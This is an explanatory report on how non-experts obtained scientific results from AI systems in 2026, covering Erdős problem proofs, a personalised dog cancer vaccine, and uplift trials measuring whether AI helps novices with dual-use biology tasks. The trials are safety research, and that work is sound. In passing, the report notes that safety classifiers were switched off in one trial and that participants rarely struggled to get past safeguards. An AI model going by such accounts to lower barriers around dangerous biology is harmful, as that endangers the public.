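# Non-expert access to AI-driven scientific discovery

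## What it means to get a discovery by asking a machine

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, pasted a problem that had been unsolved for sixty years into ChatGPT and got a proof from a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he knew nothing about the problem's history. Specialists who read the output found the argument badly written but correct.

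AI systems give people a new kind of access to science. People can ask questions in fields they have never studied, and some receive results that nobody had before. The clearest cases so far are in mathematics. People also ask these systems about biology, chemistry and medicine, where someone may act on the answer, and a mistake or malicious intent can hurt people other than the person who asked.

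### Non-experts, answer systems and discoveries

A non-expert is a person without training in the field the question belongs to, whatever their skills elsewhere. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) writes as a programmer and self-described "math noob", and so counts as a non-expert in mathematics. A Nobel laureate in physics is a non-expert in virology. Long practice with chatbots does not make someone an expert in the field either, though it may well improve their results.

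An answer system is an AI system that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a result, either in one reply or after long work by agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out many steps by itself). The time this takes varies a good deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the run behind Price's proof took about 80 minutes and that writing it up as a paper took another 30.

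Ordinary language is the part of the definition that gives non-experts access. Programs that design proteins or molecules have existed for years, but users had to know how to operate them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes developers adding chat interfaces to such software so that inexpert users can run it. The program and the chat interface together make an answer system. It is unclear how much easier this makes the tools to use in practice because, as the report notes, hardly anyone has studied it.

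A discovery is a correct result that nobody knew before. Scientific American notes that many AI "solutions" to the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to be less original than they first looked. An answer can also be new but wrong, and on the screen it looks just like a discovery.

The definition does not depend on how important the discovery is or how much a human helped. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems from level 0, an ordinary computational tool, to level 5, a system that finds its own problems and runs whole research programmes without human intervention. The scale measures only independence, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

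### Finding, applying, discovering

An answer system can find known information, apply known methods to a new case, or produce a new result, and people often confuse the three.

The most familiar way to get a discovery by asking a machine is to have it find something already known. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to locate references for one of the lemmas in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the paper that grew out of Price's proof. The facts were already in print but had to be tracked down.

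IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a discovery made by applying an established method. The historian Mark Humphries gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, which showed a common travel route from Montreal to Fort William, and asked who had made it. The model named a French aristocrat and located a travel journal of his, cited in a 2014 dissertation. Archival historians have always matched documents against known records, and Humphries could confirm this match by the usual means, comparing the handwriting and the travel descriptions.

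Price's theorem is a discovery: the conjecture dates from 1966 and no proof of it existed anywhere to find.

There is no sharp line between applying a known method and making a discovery. After the primitive-sets work, Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 to apply similar methods to another of Erdős's questions and obtained a constant, 0.618…, that nobody had determined. This was an application of a method and also, strictly, a discovery. The cycle double cover conjecture is a similar case. It is a claim from the 1970s about covering a network with loops so that each connection lies on exactly two of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it in July 2026, and Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried.

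For a non-expert, these kinds of answer differ in how they can be checked. Someone who asks for known information can open the source, and someone who asks for a standard method on a new case can consult a practitioner or a textbook to see whether the method fits. With a discovery, there is nothing to look up. A non-expert also may not know which kind they have received, because the machine presents them all in the same confident prose.

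### From the question to the consequences

A question affects people through five stages: choosing the question, producing the answer, checking it, putting it into practice, and bearing the consequences.

Choosing a problem takes more knowledge than it seems to. A specialist knows which questions are open, which matter, and which look ready to be solved. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) even argues that posing problems requires a broader skillset than solving them. But a non-expert can borrow this knowledge. Price took a problem from a public website that a mathematician maintains. Abramov asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that contains infinite and infinitely small quantities as well as ordinary ones. The suggestion was a fifty-year-old conjecture of John Conway's.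 With ordinary whole numbers, the two sides of an equation such as 10 × 21 = 6 × 35 are always made of the same factors, grouped differently. Here the factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Conway conjectured that the "whole numbers" among the surreals behave the same way.

Answer systems have most visibly taken over the work of producing answers. Checking has changed less evenly. Abramov's proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it passed a public registry's automated checks. Lean can establish that a proof proves its stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the one Conway had in mind. For that, Abramov relied on a few people who knew both Lean and the field.

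In mathematics there is almost nothing to carry out, since a theorem is finished once someone has proved it, but in biology carrying out the experiments may be most of the work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person, and that there is a wide gap between describing a procedure with an AI's help and performing it. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI-generated proteins often do not work as intended, so someone has to test them. Cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments on instructions sent remotely, may narrow the gap. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) mentions them as a way to open procedures to a broader community.

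Scientific results usually carry people's names. The primitive-sets paper, whose eight authors include Price, discloses that an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the first proof of the main theorem, and states that the human authors produced and reviewed the final proofs. If there is a mistake, readers know whom to ask. A person who gets an answer in a private chat and acts on it has made no such statement.

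Before answer systems, scientists learned most of the skills needed to make and use a discovery through one long training. The years that taught a virologist to produce a result also taught them which question to ask, how to spot a bad answer and how to do the experiment. Training therefore limited who could act on advanced knowledge, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. It selected for patience, money and opportunity much more than for good intentions, kept out curious amateurs along with dangerous ones, and did nothing about trained people who meant harm. But most people able to act on advanced knowledge had spent years among teachers and colleagues who could see what they were working on.

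Accounts of what happens when expertise filters out fewer people tend to stress either the benefits or the dangers. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) presents a lower "cost of curiosity" and wider access to mathematical exploration as benefits. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI can lower the barriers of expertise around biological and chemical weapons and so allow more people to cause harm. Both can be true, and much depends on whether the steps that answer systems have not taken over still hold people back. Experts disagree about this. Some think harmful capabilities mainly make already skilled people more efficient, while others think they enable beginners.

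### What answer systems can do in December 2026

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the field's best-known list of open questions. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts two more solutions announced during the year with AI's help, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained with Claude in November. IO+ reports that a Google DeepMind system combining language models with Lean solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years.

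Results in other fields are harder to assess. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, developed at length with GPT-6 Astra. Reactions ranged from praise for its perseverance to the charge that it was a "publicity stunt", and physics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to settle the matter. In biology, Bengio and colleagues had reported in February that AI "co-scientists" rediscovered findings that human researchers had not yet published, and that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. These results suggest considerable knowledge, but they do not show how much someone with no laboratory experience could do with it.

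Many of the headline results come from experts who steer a model, which is a different activity from typing in one question. Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, give an unusually full record of the expert kind. Jamming is the transition at which a dense packing of spheres becomes rigid, and three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, describe what happens near it. Calculations had given *a* = 0.29213… and *b* = 0.70787…, which add up to 1 as precisely as anyone cared to compute. Nobody could prove that they must. The two physicists sent Claude 40 prompts. They first had it solve the equations numerically, to test the conjecture to high precision, and only at the end asked for a proof. The core of that proof is one identity:

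*c*(*D* − 2*N*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*K*

Here *N*, *D* and *K* are integrals built from the solutions of the equations. Earlier theory gives *D* = 2*N*, so the left side is zero. If *K* is not zero, *a* + *b* must equal 1.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow that last step, but it takes someone who knows the equations to judge whether the earlier theory implies *D* = 2*N* and whether *K* stays above zero. Parisi and Zamponi credit the model with deriving the proof essentially by itself, under minimal supervision. They used their own expertise mostly to choose the question and check the answer. They found inconsistencies in an early version, which the model then corrected, and they cut obscure, unnecessary passages. A non-expert who stopped at that early version would have kept the inconsistencies.

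Steering can go further than this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using an AI system for mathematical discovery who usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. They rewrote the scores the system used to evaluate its own attempts, and added penalties and cross-checks to keep it away from plainly absurd solutions, which requires knowing what an absurd solution looks like.

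The number of prompts doesn't reliably show whether the person asking is an expert. A single prompt can contain a good deal of expertise. People with long experience of prompting models wrote the one OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture. They instructed the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. In May 2026, the company disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof involved no back-and-forth with a human, according to *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior* (2026). Non-experts can also steer a model, up to a point. Abramov began with plain requests to solve Conway's conjecture, which failed, and needed a month of free time to get the proof.

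### Is it right, who can check it, who answers for it

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the ordinary internet alone. A chatbot that repeats what a search would have found gives no uplift, however alarming or impressive its answer looks. Uplift is hardest to judge when a task depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, such as a feel for when a laboratory step has gone wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe it as something people typically acquire only through years of practice. One of the main aims of uplift studies is to find out whether AI can pass this knowledge on in text.

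Verification means showing that a result is correct without trusting the system that produced it. This can be done with a check in Lean, an experiment, or a careful reading by a specialist, but not by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Verification does not show whether a result is safe to share, because much scientific knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Understanding what makes a virus dangerous helps people design vaccines but could also help someone spread the disease, and a correct answer is more useful for both purposes.

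Anyone who holds an answer they could not have produced themselves needs to know whether it is right, who can check it, and who is responsible for it. When a trained person did the work, others could usually ask that person all three questions.

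## What non-experts have obtained so far

In the best-documented cases, one person made the request, and several other people and programs shared the rest of the work. Working out what the non-expert obtained alone requires knowing who chose the question, who had the idea, who checked it, who carried it out and who paid.

### Liam Price and the primitive sets

The problem Price pasted into ChatGPT, number 1196 on the public website of Erdős's problems, concerns primitive sets. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, since 4 divides 12. The prime numbers form a primitive set. So do the numbers from 101 to 200, because doubling even the smallest gives 202.

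Erdős gave every primitive set *A* a score, which mathematicians call the Erdős sum:

*f*(*A*) = the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all numbers *a* in *A*

The logarithm is natural, so the number 2 adds about 0.72 to the score, 3 adds about 0.30 and 101 only about 0.002. Even an infinite set can therefore have a modest total. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in his 2022 doctoral thesis that no primitive set scores higher than the primes, which score about 1.6366. Problem 1196 is about sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is at least *x*, the highest possible score falls to 1 as *x* grows. Lichtman tried to prove this too, but could only show that the limit was at most about 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof lowered that bound to 1, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as a constant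 divided by log *x*.

The proof uses a random chain of numbers that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a randomly chosen whole number at each step, giving, for example, 1, 2, 4, 12. Each number in the chain divides all the later ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of any primitive set. The probabilities of hitting the members therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain can be built to pass through each large number *n* with a probability very close to 1/(*n* log *n*), then the Erdős sum of a primitive set of large numbers cannot be much above 1.

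The argument depends on the rule for choosing the multipliers, which is easier to state in reverse, as a rule for dividing a number down to 1. Alexeev and colleagues explain that earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so that 12 goes to 4, then to 2, then to 1. By itself, that rule gives a limit of about 1.78. The new rule chooses a divisor *q* of *n* at random, with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*, and replaces *n* with *n*/*q*. The von Mangoldt function Λ(*q*) equals log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. From 12, the chain can divide by 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 28%, 44% and 28%. These add up to 100% because log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12, and a similar identity holds for every whole number. A chain with this rule reaches large numbers at the required rate.

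Number theorists knew the identity well and used it in related areas, but nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

Price was giving Erdős problems to the model on an idle Monday afternoon to see what it would produce, and this time the answer looked right. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge and an occasional collaborator, who realised that it was special and alerted the experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. In the discussion below Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's page on the website, Tao wrote that AI-generated proofs tend to dwell on routine steps and pass over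 the most original ones.

Lichtman and Tao shortened the argument, and the company Math Inc. used its system Gauss to formalize a version of it in Lean. Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. The first two were extremely fast in this case. Digesting the proof, or working out how it relates to earlier work and where else it leads, was slower and needed experts. It also led to a good deal of new mathematics, as Alexeev and colleagues used the method to settle three more open conjectures. Another autonomous run of the model proved one of them, and humans suggested the key steps for other results in their paper.

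It apparently mattered very little that Price was the one who asked. Arb Research later gave GPT-5.4 Pro the same problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight of the runs produced a proof, each after 38 to 67 minutes. Almost all of these proofs used a random chain, though none featured the von Mangoldt rule as prominently as the original did. Anyone with the right subscription who picked problem 1196 that month would probably have got a proof.

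This makes the case good evidence that non-experts can have real access, because the result depended little on the skill of the person writing the prompt. Price had a habit of trying open problems, and he knew someone with enough mathematics to see that the answer deserved an expert's time. Barreto was not a typical outsider, since he said, according to The Decoder, that he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team. The pair started with the free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher who wanted to encourage them then gave each of them a Pro subscription.

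### Paul Conyngham and Rosie

Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, needed several laboratories to get a treatment for his dog Rosie.

Conyngham's dog Rosie had mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. *One man, his dog, and ChatGPT* (Business Recorder, 2026) reports that a vet twice dismissed it as a rash before a biopsy in 2024 showed that it was terminal. Chemotherapy, surgery and standard immunotherapy failed to stop it. Conyngham counts as a non-expert because he had no training in biology or medicine, but he had more technical experience than most pet owners. *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI* (Ma, 2026) describes him as an electrical and computing engineer who had been a director of Australia's Data Science and AI Association.

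Conyngham discussed cancer therapies at length with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots suggested immunotherapy, recommended sequencing Rosie's genome and pointed him to the University of New South Wales (UNSW). He then used them to search the sequencing data for neoantigens, altered proteins found on tumour cells but not healthy ones, which the immune system can learn to attack. He also used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to examine the mutated proteins as possible targets. The search first led to an existing immunotherapy drug, but its maker would not provide it. The fallback was an mRNA vaccine made for Rosie alone, which would carry the instructions for her tumour's neoantigens to train her immune system to recognise them.

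Scientists did all the laboratory work. In *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, Roberts describes how Martin Smith, a computational biologist at UNSW, sequenced the tumour after hesitating over the computing the analysis would require. Pall Thordarson, director of the university's RNA Institute, received the finished design. His team had made hundreds of therapeutic mRNA molecules but never a cancer vaccine, and produced this one in less than two months. Conyngham meanwhile worked on a lengthy ethics application, again with help from chatbots. Rosie had her first injection at the University of Queensland in December 2025 and a booster in February.

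People close to the case and people outside it disagree about how much of the design to credit to AI. Thordarson finds it remarkable that someone without a background in biology, medicine or chemistry identified the neoantigens using AI. Nick Semenkovich of the Medical College of Wisconsin, who had no part in the work, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Business Recorder, that Conyngham and UNSW had published no scientific details beyond a press release and interviews. Outsiders therefore could not judge how much AI had helped, or whether the vaccine worked as intended. Thordarson saw the design firsthand, but he also has a stake in the story. His account does establish that a non-expert using chatbots produced a design that a professional laboratory was willing to make.

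Rosie's largest tumour shrank dramatically, and within weeks she jumped a fence to chase a rabbit. Other tumours responded less well, and she needed another operation. She had received a checkpoint inhibitor along with the vaccine, a drug that keeps tumours from switching off the immune cells that attack them, and Thordarson says it is hard to tell which treatment helped more. Steven Lin of the MD Anderson Cancer Center and his collaborators have found that ordinary mRNA vaccines against Covid can make tumours more sensitive to checkpoint inhibitors. The vaccine might therefore have helped Rosie even if Conyngham and the chatbots had picked the wrong targets.

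The cancer came back after a later operation, according to Gamgee's *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), the press release that introduced Conyngham's new company on 17 August. The release refers to the dog's death only by saying that her story "may have ended". *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Conyngham announced her death himself and blamed the time it took to make a second vaccine after the tumour had developed resistance to the first. It also reports that his whole effort took a year and cost $20,000, including $3,000 for sequencing.

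Gamgee plans to sell personalised cancer vaccines for dogs and eventually extend the approach to humans. The Verge's *Of course the ChatGPT dog cancer vaccine spawned a startup* objects that the company is based on one dog whose improvement nobody can clearly attribute to the vaccine. Conyngham credits the treatment with adding years to Rosie's life, according to the same article, but news of her death came less than nine months after her first injection. Gamgee is now running a study in Australia that could provide better evidence, but Thordarson says it is meant to test whether vets can deliver the treatment safely and consistently, which is a different question from whether it shrinks tumours.

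Since the story spread worldwide, Smith's team has had requests from people with a sick cat, dog or aunt. He says the team finds it hard to help them. These people can have the same conversations with ChatGPT as Conyngham did, but they still need a university to sequence the tumour and make the vaccine.

### Douglas Yao and Sid Sijbrandij

In September 2026 Douglas Yao posted a picture on X of a vial of yellow powder. He described it as a new schizophrenia drug that ChatGPT had designed and he had made in his garage. *Man Announces That He Has Synthesized a New Schizophrenia Treatment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, by Yao's own account, he used AI to design several thousand molecules in a year, taught himself synthetic chemistry, made a hundred of the compounds and began testing them in cells and mice.

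Wilkins calls Yao a biochemist. If so, he was trained in how a molecule might act in the body but not in how to make one. A biochemist is much more likely than most people to tell a plausible drug candidate from an absurd one, so his success in getting designs out of ChatGPT is weak evidence of what someone without that background would get. The self-taught chemistry is more interesting as evidence about non-experts, but Yao's own account is the only source for it. A photograph of a powder doesn't show that the vial holds the intended compound, let alone that the compound has any effect on schizophrenia.

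Sid Sijbrandij fits the definition of a non-expert more easily. He studied engineering physics and management science, co-founded the software company GitLab and had no medical training when doctors found a tumour in his spine in November 2022. It was osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. He went through surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, but the cancer returned in 2024. Sijbrandij (2026) recounts in *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* that his oncologist had nothing left to recommend and no clinical trial would fit him. He stepped down as GitLab's chief executive and made his own treatment his job.

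He is also a billionaire, and he hired the expertise he lacked. The Century of Biology's *Going Founder Mode On Cancer* describes how private medical practices helped him get every available diagnostic test as often as possible, and how companies and academic researchers tailored treatments to his tumour. He aimed to have more than ten such treatments. To run the effort, he recruited Jacob Stern from 10x Genomics, which makes instruments that measure which genes are active in single cells. A notice from SIOP, the international society for childhood cancer, gives Stern's title as "CEO of Team Sid". The team wrote more than 1,000 pages of notes in 2025 alone.

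OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer* says that Sijbrandij used the chatbot to connect new test results with the medical literature, hypotheses and questions for specialists. It also says that this process ultimately saved his life, a conclusion in which OpenAI has an obvious interest. But even in OpenAI's account, the chatbot's output reached specialists as questions, and the specialists tested him and made and gave him the drugs.

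By August 2026 Sijbrandij had gone more than a year without measurable disease. Scott McKinney, an OpenAI researcher who has the same cancer, said at a company event that patients typically survive for months after it recurs. But Sijbrandij deliberately took treatments in parallel, so it is hard to tell which of them worked, and harder to tell what ChatGPT added. He calls it an "n=1 case". Anyone can use his sequencing data, scans and laboratory results, which he has released through the Registry of Open Data on AWS as *Sid Sijbrandij's osteosarcoma dataset*.

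Some of what helped Sijbrandij had nothing to do with AI. During his first round of treatment he received an experimental, more targeted chemotherapy from a start-up called Shasqi. The drug's trial had already closed, but he was the company's largest investor and a friend of its founder, and together they obtained permission from the US drug regulator for a trial with him as the only patient. A chatbot could have told another osteosarcoma patient that the drug existed, but it could not have provided those connections. Sijbrandij estimates that a personalised therapy for one person costs about $1 million.

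### The attempts nobody reports

All four stories became public because they seemed to be successes. Tao raised this selection problem about Price's proof within days. He pointed out that people were running these models on Erdős problems thousands of times, and that almost only the successes were reaching the forum. He suggested that the model's reasoning might contain no clever strategy, and that the model might simply have tried enough approaches for one to work. He proposed that someone rerun the problem, announce the experiment beforehand and promise to publish the outcome whatever it was.

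Eight of Arb Research's ten runs produced a proof, so luck can't have been the main reason the model solved number 1196. The runs do not show how often a non-expert who picks an open problem gets a proof, because Arb Research chose a problem the model was already known to have solved. Estimating that rate would require a record of everything Price, Barreto and other amateurs have tried, including the failures.

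Some failures become public, usually because someone had already announced them as successes. In autumn 2025, OpenAI employees said on X that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. heise online's *Creative solution* recounts how Tao and Thomas Bloom, who runs the problem website, then clarified that the model had only found published solutions. Those claims came from a well-known company and concerned a list that specialists watch, whereas nobody hears about it when an amateur gets a bad proof and closes the window.

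The medical success stories also contain failures. Yao's post showed one vial out of a hundred compounds and several thousand designs. Conyngham's first choice of drug never arrived, and his second vaccine came too late. The worldwide coverage of Rosie came in March 2026, when her tumours had shrunk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it an "amazing story". A reader who stopped following the story then would still believe that the dog was getting better. The people with the most reason to keep such stories circulating also have something to sell, as OpenAI and Gamgee do.

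Harm is probably even harder to see. An owner whose AI-assisted treatment shortened a pet's life has little reason to contact a newspaper. A patient who dropped a working therapy on a chatbot's advice may never connect that decision with getting worse. So a handful of published cases can establish that a non-expert can get a new proof or a usable vaccine design, but not how often people succeed or get hurt. To measure that, researchers have to give many non-experts the same task, some with AI and some without, and count every result.

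The table sets out who supplied what in the four cases, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Case | Question | Idea | Check | Execution | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Erdős and colleagues; Price picked it from a website | GPT-5.4 Pro | Barreto, Lichtman and Tao; Lean proof by Math Inc. | None needed beyond the write-up, by eight authors | Pro subscription, a gift |
| Conyngham | Conyngham | Conyngham with chatbots and AlphaFold; shares unclear | Ethics review beforehand; effect of the vaccine unproven | UNSW and the University of Queensland | Conyngham, about $20,000 |
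| Yao | Yao | ChatGPT, by Yao's account | Yao's own tests in cells and mice, under way | Yao | Not reported |
| Sijbrandij | Sijbrandij | Sijbrandij, Stern and specialists, with ChatGPT | Repeated diagnostic tests; data open to all | Hospitals, companies and academic laboratories | Sijbrandij |

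## How much AI adds to a non-expert's ability

Researchers have run several trials comparing how non-experts do the same tasks with and without AI. AI made them much better at answering hard biology questions at a desk, but it made no clear difference to how many of them finished the work in a real laboratory. Both results come from models released in 2025. Researchers have since argued over why the results differ and whether newer models would help more in the laboratory.

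### How researchers measure uplift

In an uplift trial, a treatment group uses AI and the internet, while a control group uses only the internet. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random, so any difference in talent or patience between the groups is due to chance. If 30% of the people with AI complete a task, the uplift is large if only 10% of the control group do, and zero if 30% do.

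The usual measure is the risk ratio, a term from medicine. It is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so 1 means no difference and 2 means the success rate was twice as high with AI. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, the risk ratio is 2.5, but the odds rise from 0.25 successes per failure to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. Anyone who mistakes an odds ratio like this for a risk ratio will overestimate the uplift.

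Chance can skew the results of any trial with a limited number of people, so researchers also give a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Roughly, the interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well. A risk ratio of 1.5 with an interval from 0.8 to 2.8 could mean that AI slightly lowers people's chance of success, has no effect, or almost triples it. Such a result shows that the trial was too small to tell whether AI helps, though people often take it as proof that AI does not.

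### Biology questions at a desk

The clearest gains appear in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each person served as their own control. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI could compare answers from several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

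Zhang and colleagues report that AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for the novices with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The effect is large on either measure, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it. The novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong, though the scoring was strict. On several tests, an answer counted only if it included every correct statement and no false ones.

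For four of the eight sets of tasks, the study also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while the experts scored 22.2%. In molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time. Experts might well have done better with more time or with the same chatbots.

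AI did not help on one long virology design task, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. They had also accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

The study's main weakness is that its results on written questions come from only ten people, however many questions each answered. Most of them were paid on-site staff, and some participants already had experience with prompting and testing models. A larger and less practised group might have got less out of the same chatbots. Safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

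### The elicitation gap

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so many participants would have done better by giving the model the question and submitting its answer unchanged. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of general laboratory questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do by itself and what a given user gets out of it. It arises partly because people overrule correct answers. Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more tended to score higher. When a model is right more often than its user, and the user can't tell which answers are wrong, the user's corrections will on average make the answers worse. The novices also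 judged their own work poorly. Those with AI who said they were 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy, and the equally confident controls averaged about 35%.

Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard short questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This might show that a person can add something by going back and forth with several models. But the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online, which may explain part of the novices' advantage.

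The gap between what AI can do alone and what people can do with it also exists in medicine, where the person asking has to describe the problem as well as judge the answer. In a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave about 1,300 members of the public a set of health scenarios. The chatbots, which dated from 2024, usually identified a relevant condition by themselves. People using them did so much less often, and no more often than a control group using other sources. Unlike a test question, which contains all the relevant facts, a patient's description may omit the decisive symptom because the patient doesn't know it matters.

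A high score for a model alone is therefore a poor guide to what a non-expert will get from it. But the average novice's result is not an upper limit. The gap between the model's score alone and a novice's result with it can shrink when people practise, when companies build better tools around the model, or when the model is trained to prompt users for missing facts.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

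Laboratory work requires carrying out a procedure as well as knowing the correct one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of how LLM assistance affects novices' laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

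Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The organisers gave the participants safety training and told them what to achieve in each task, but not how. Participants had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and choose what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items. Everyone could search the web and watch videos. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

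The trial's main measure, registered before it began, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

So few people succeeded that a small change in their number would change the risk ratio substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it from 0.79 to about 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the probability of completing all three tasks is the product of the probabilities for each. Someone with a 40% chance at each of three separate tasks has only about a 6% chance of completing them all.

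The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A separate panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, says the result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

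Single tasks are a more sensitive measure because more people completed them. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy outside the body, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

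The researchers then combined the data from all five tasks in the trial, including a preparatory one and a final measurement, in a single statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had finished, and it concerns one typical task, whereas the main result concerns the whole sequence. The analysis suggests that a modest benefit from the AI models of mid-2025 is quite likely and a very large one is unlikely.

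The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day but became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping them, while the control group grew more certain that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, which suggests an elicitation gap. However, people who uploaded more pictures or used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture.

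### Seventy-seven people, twelve successes

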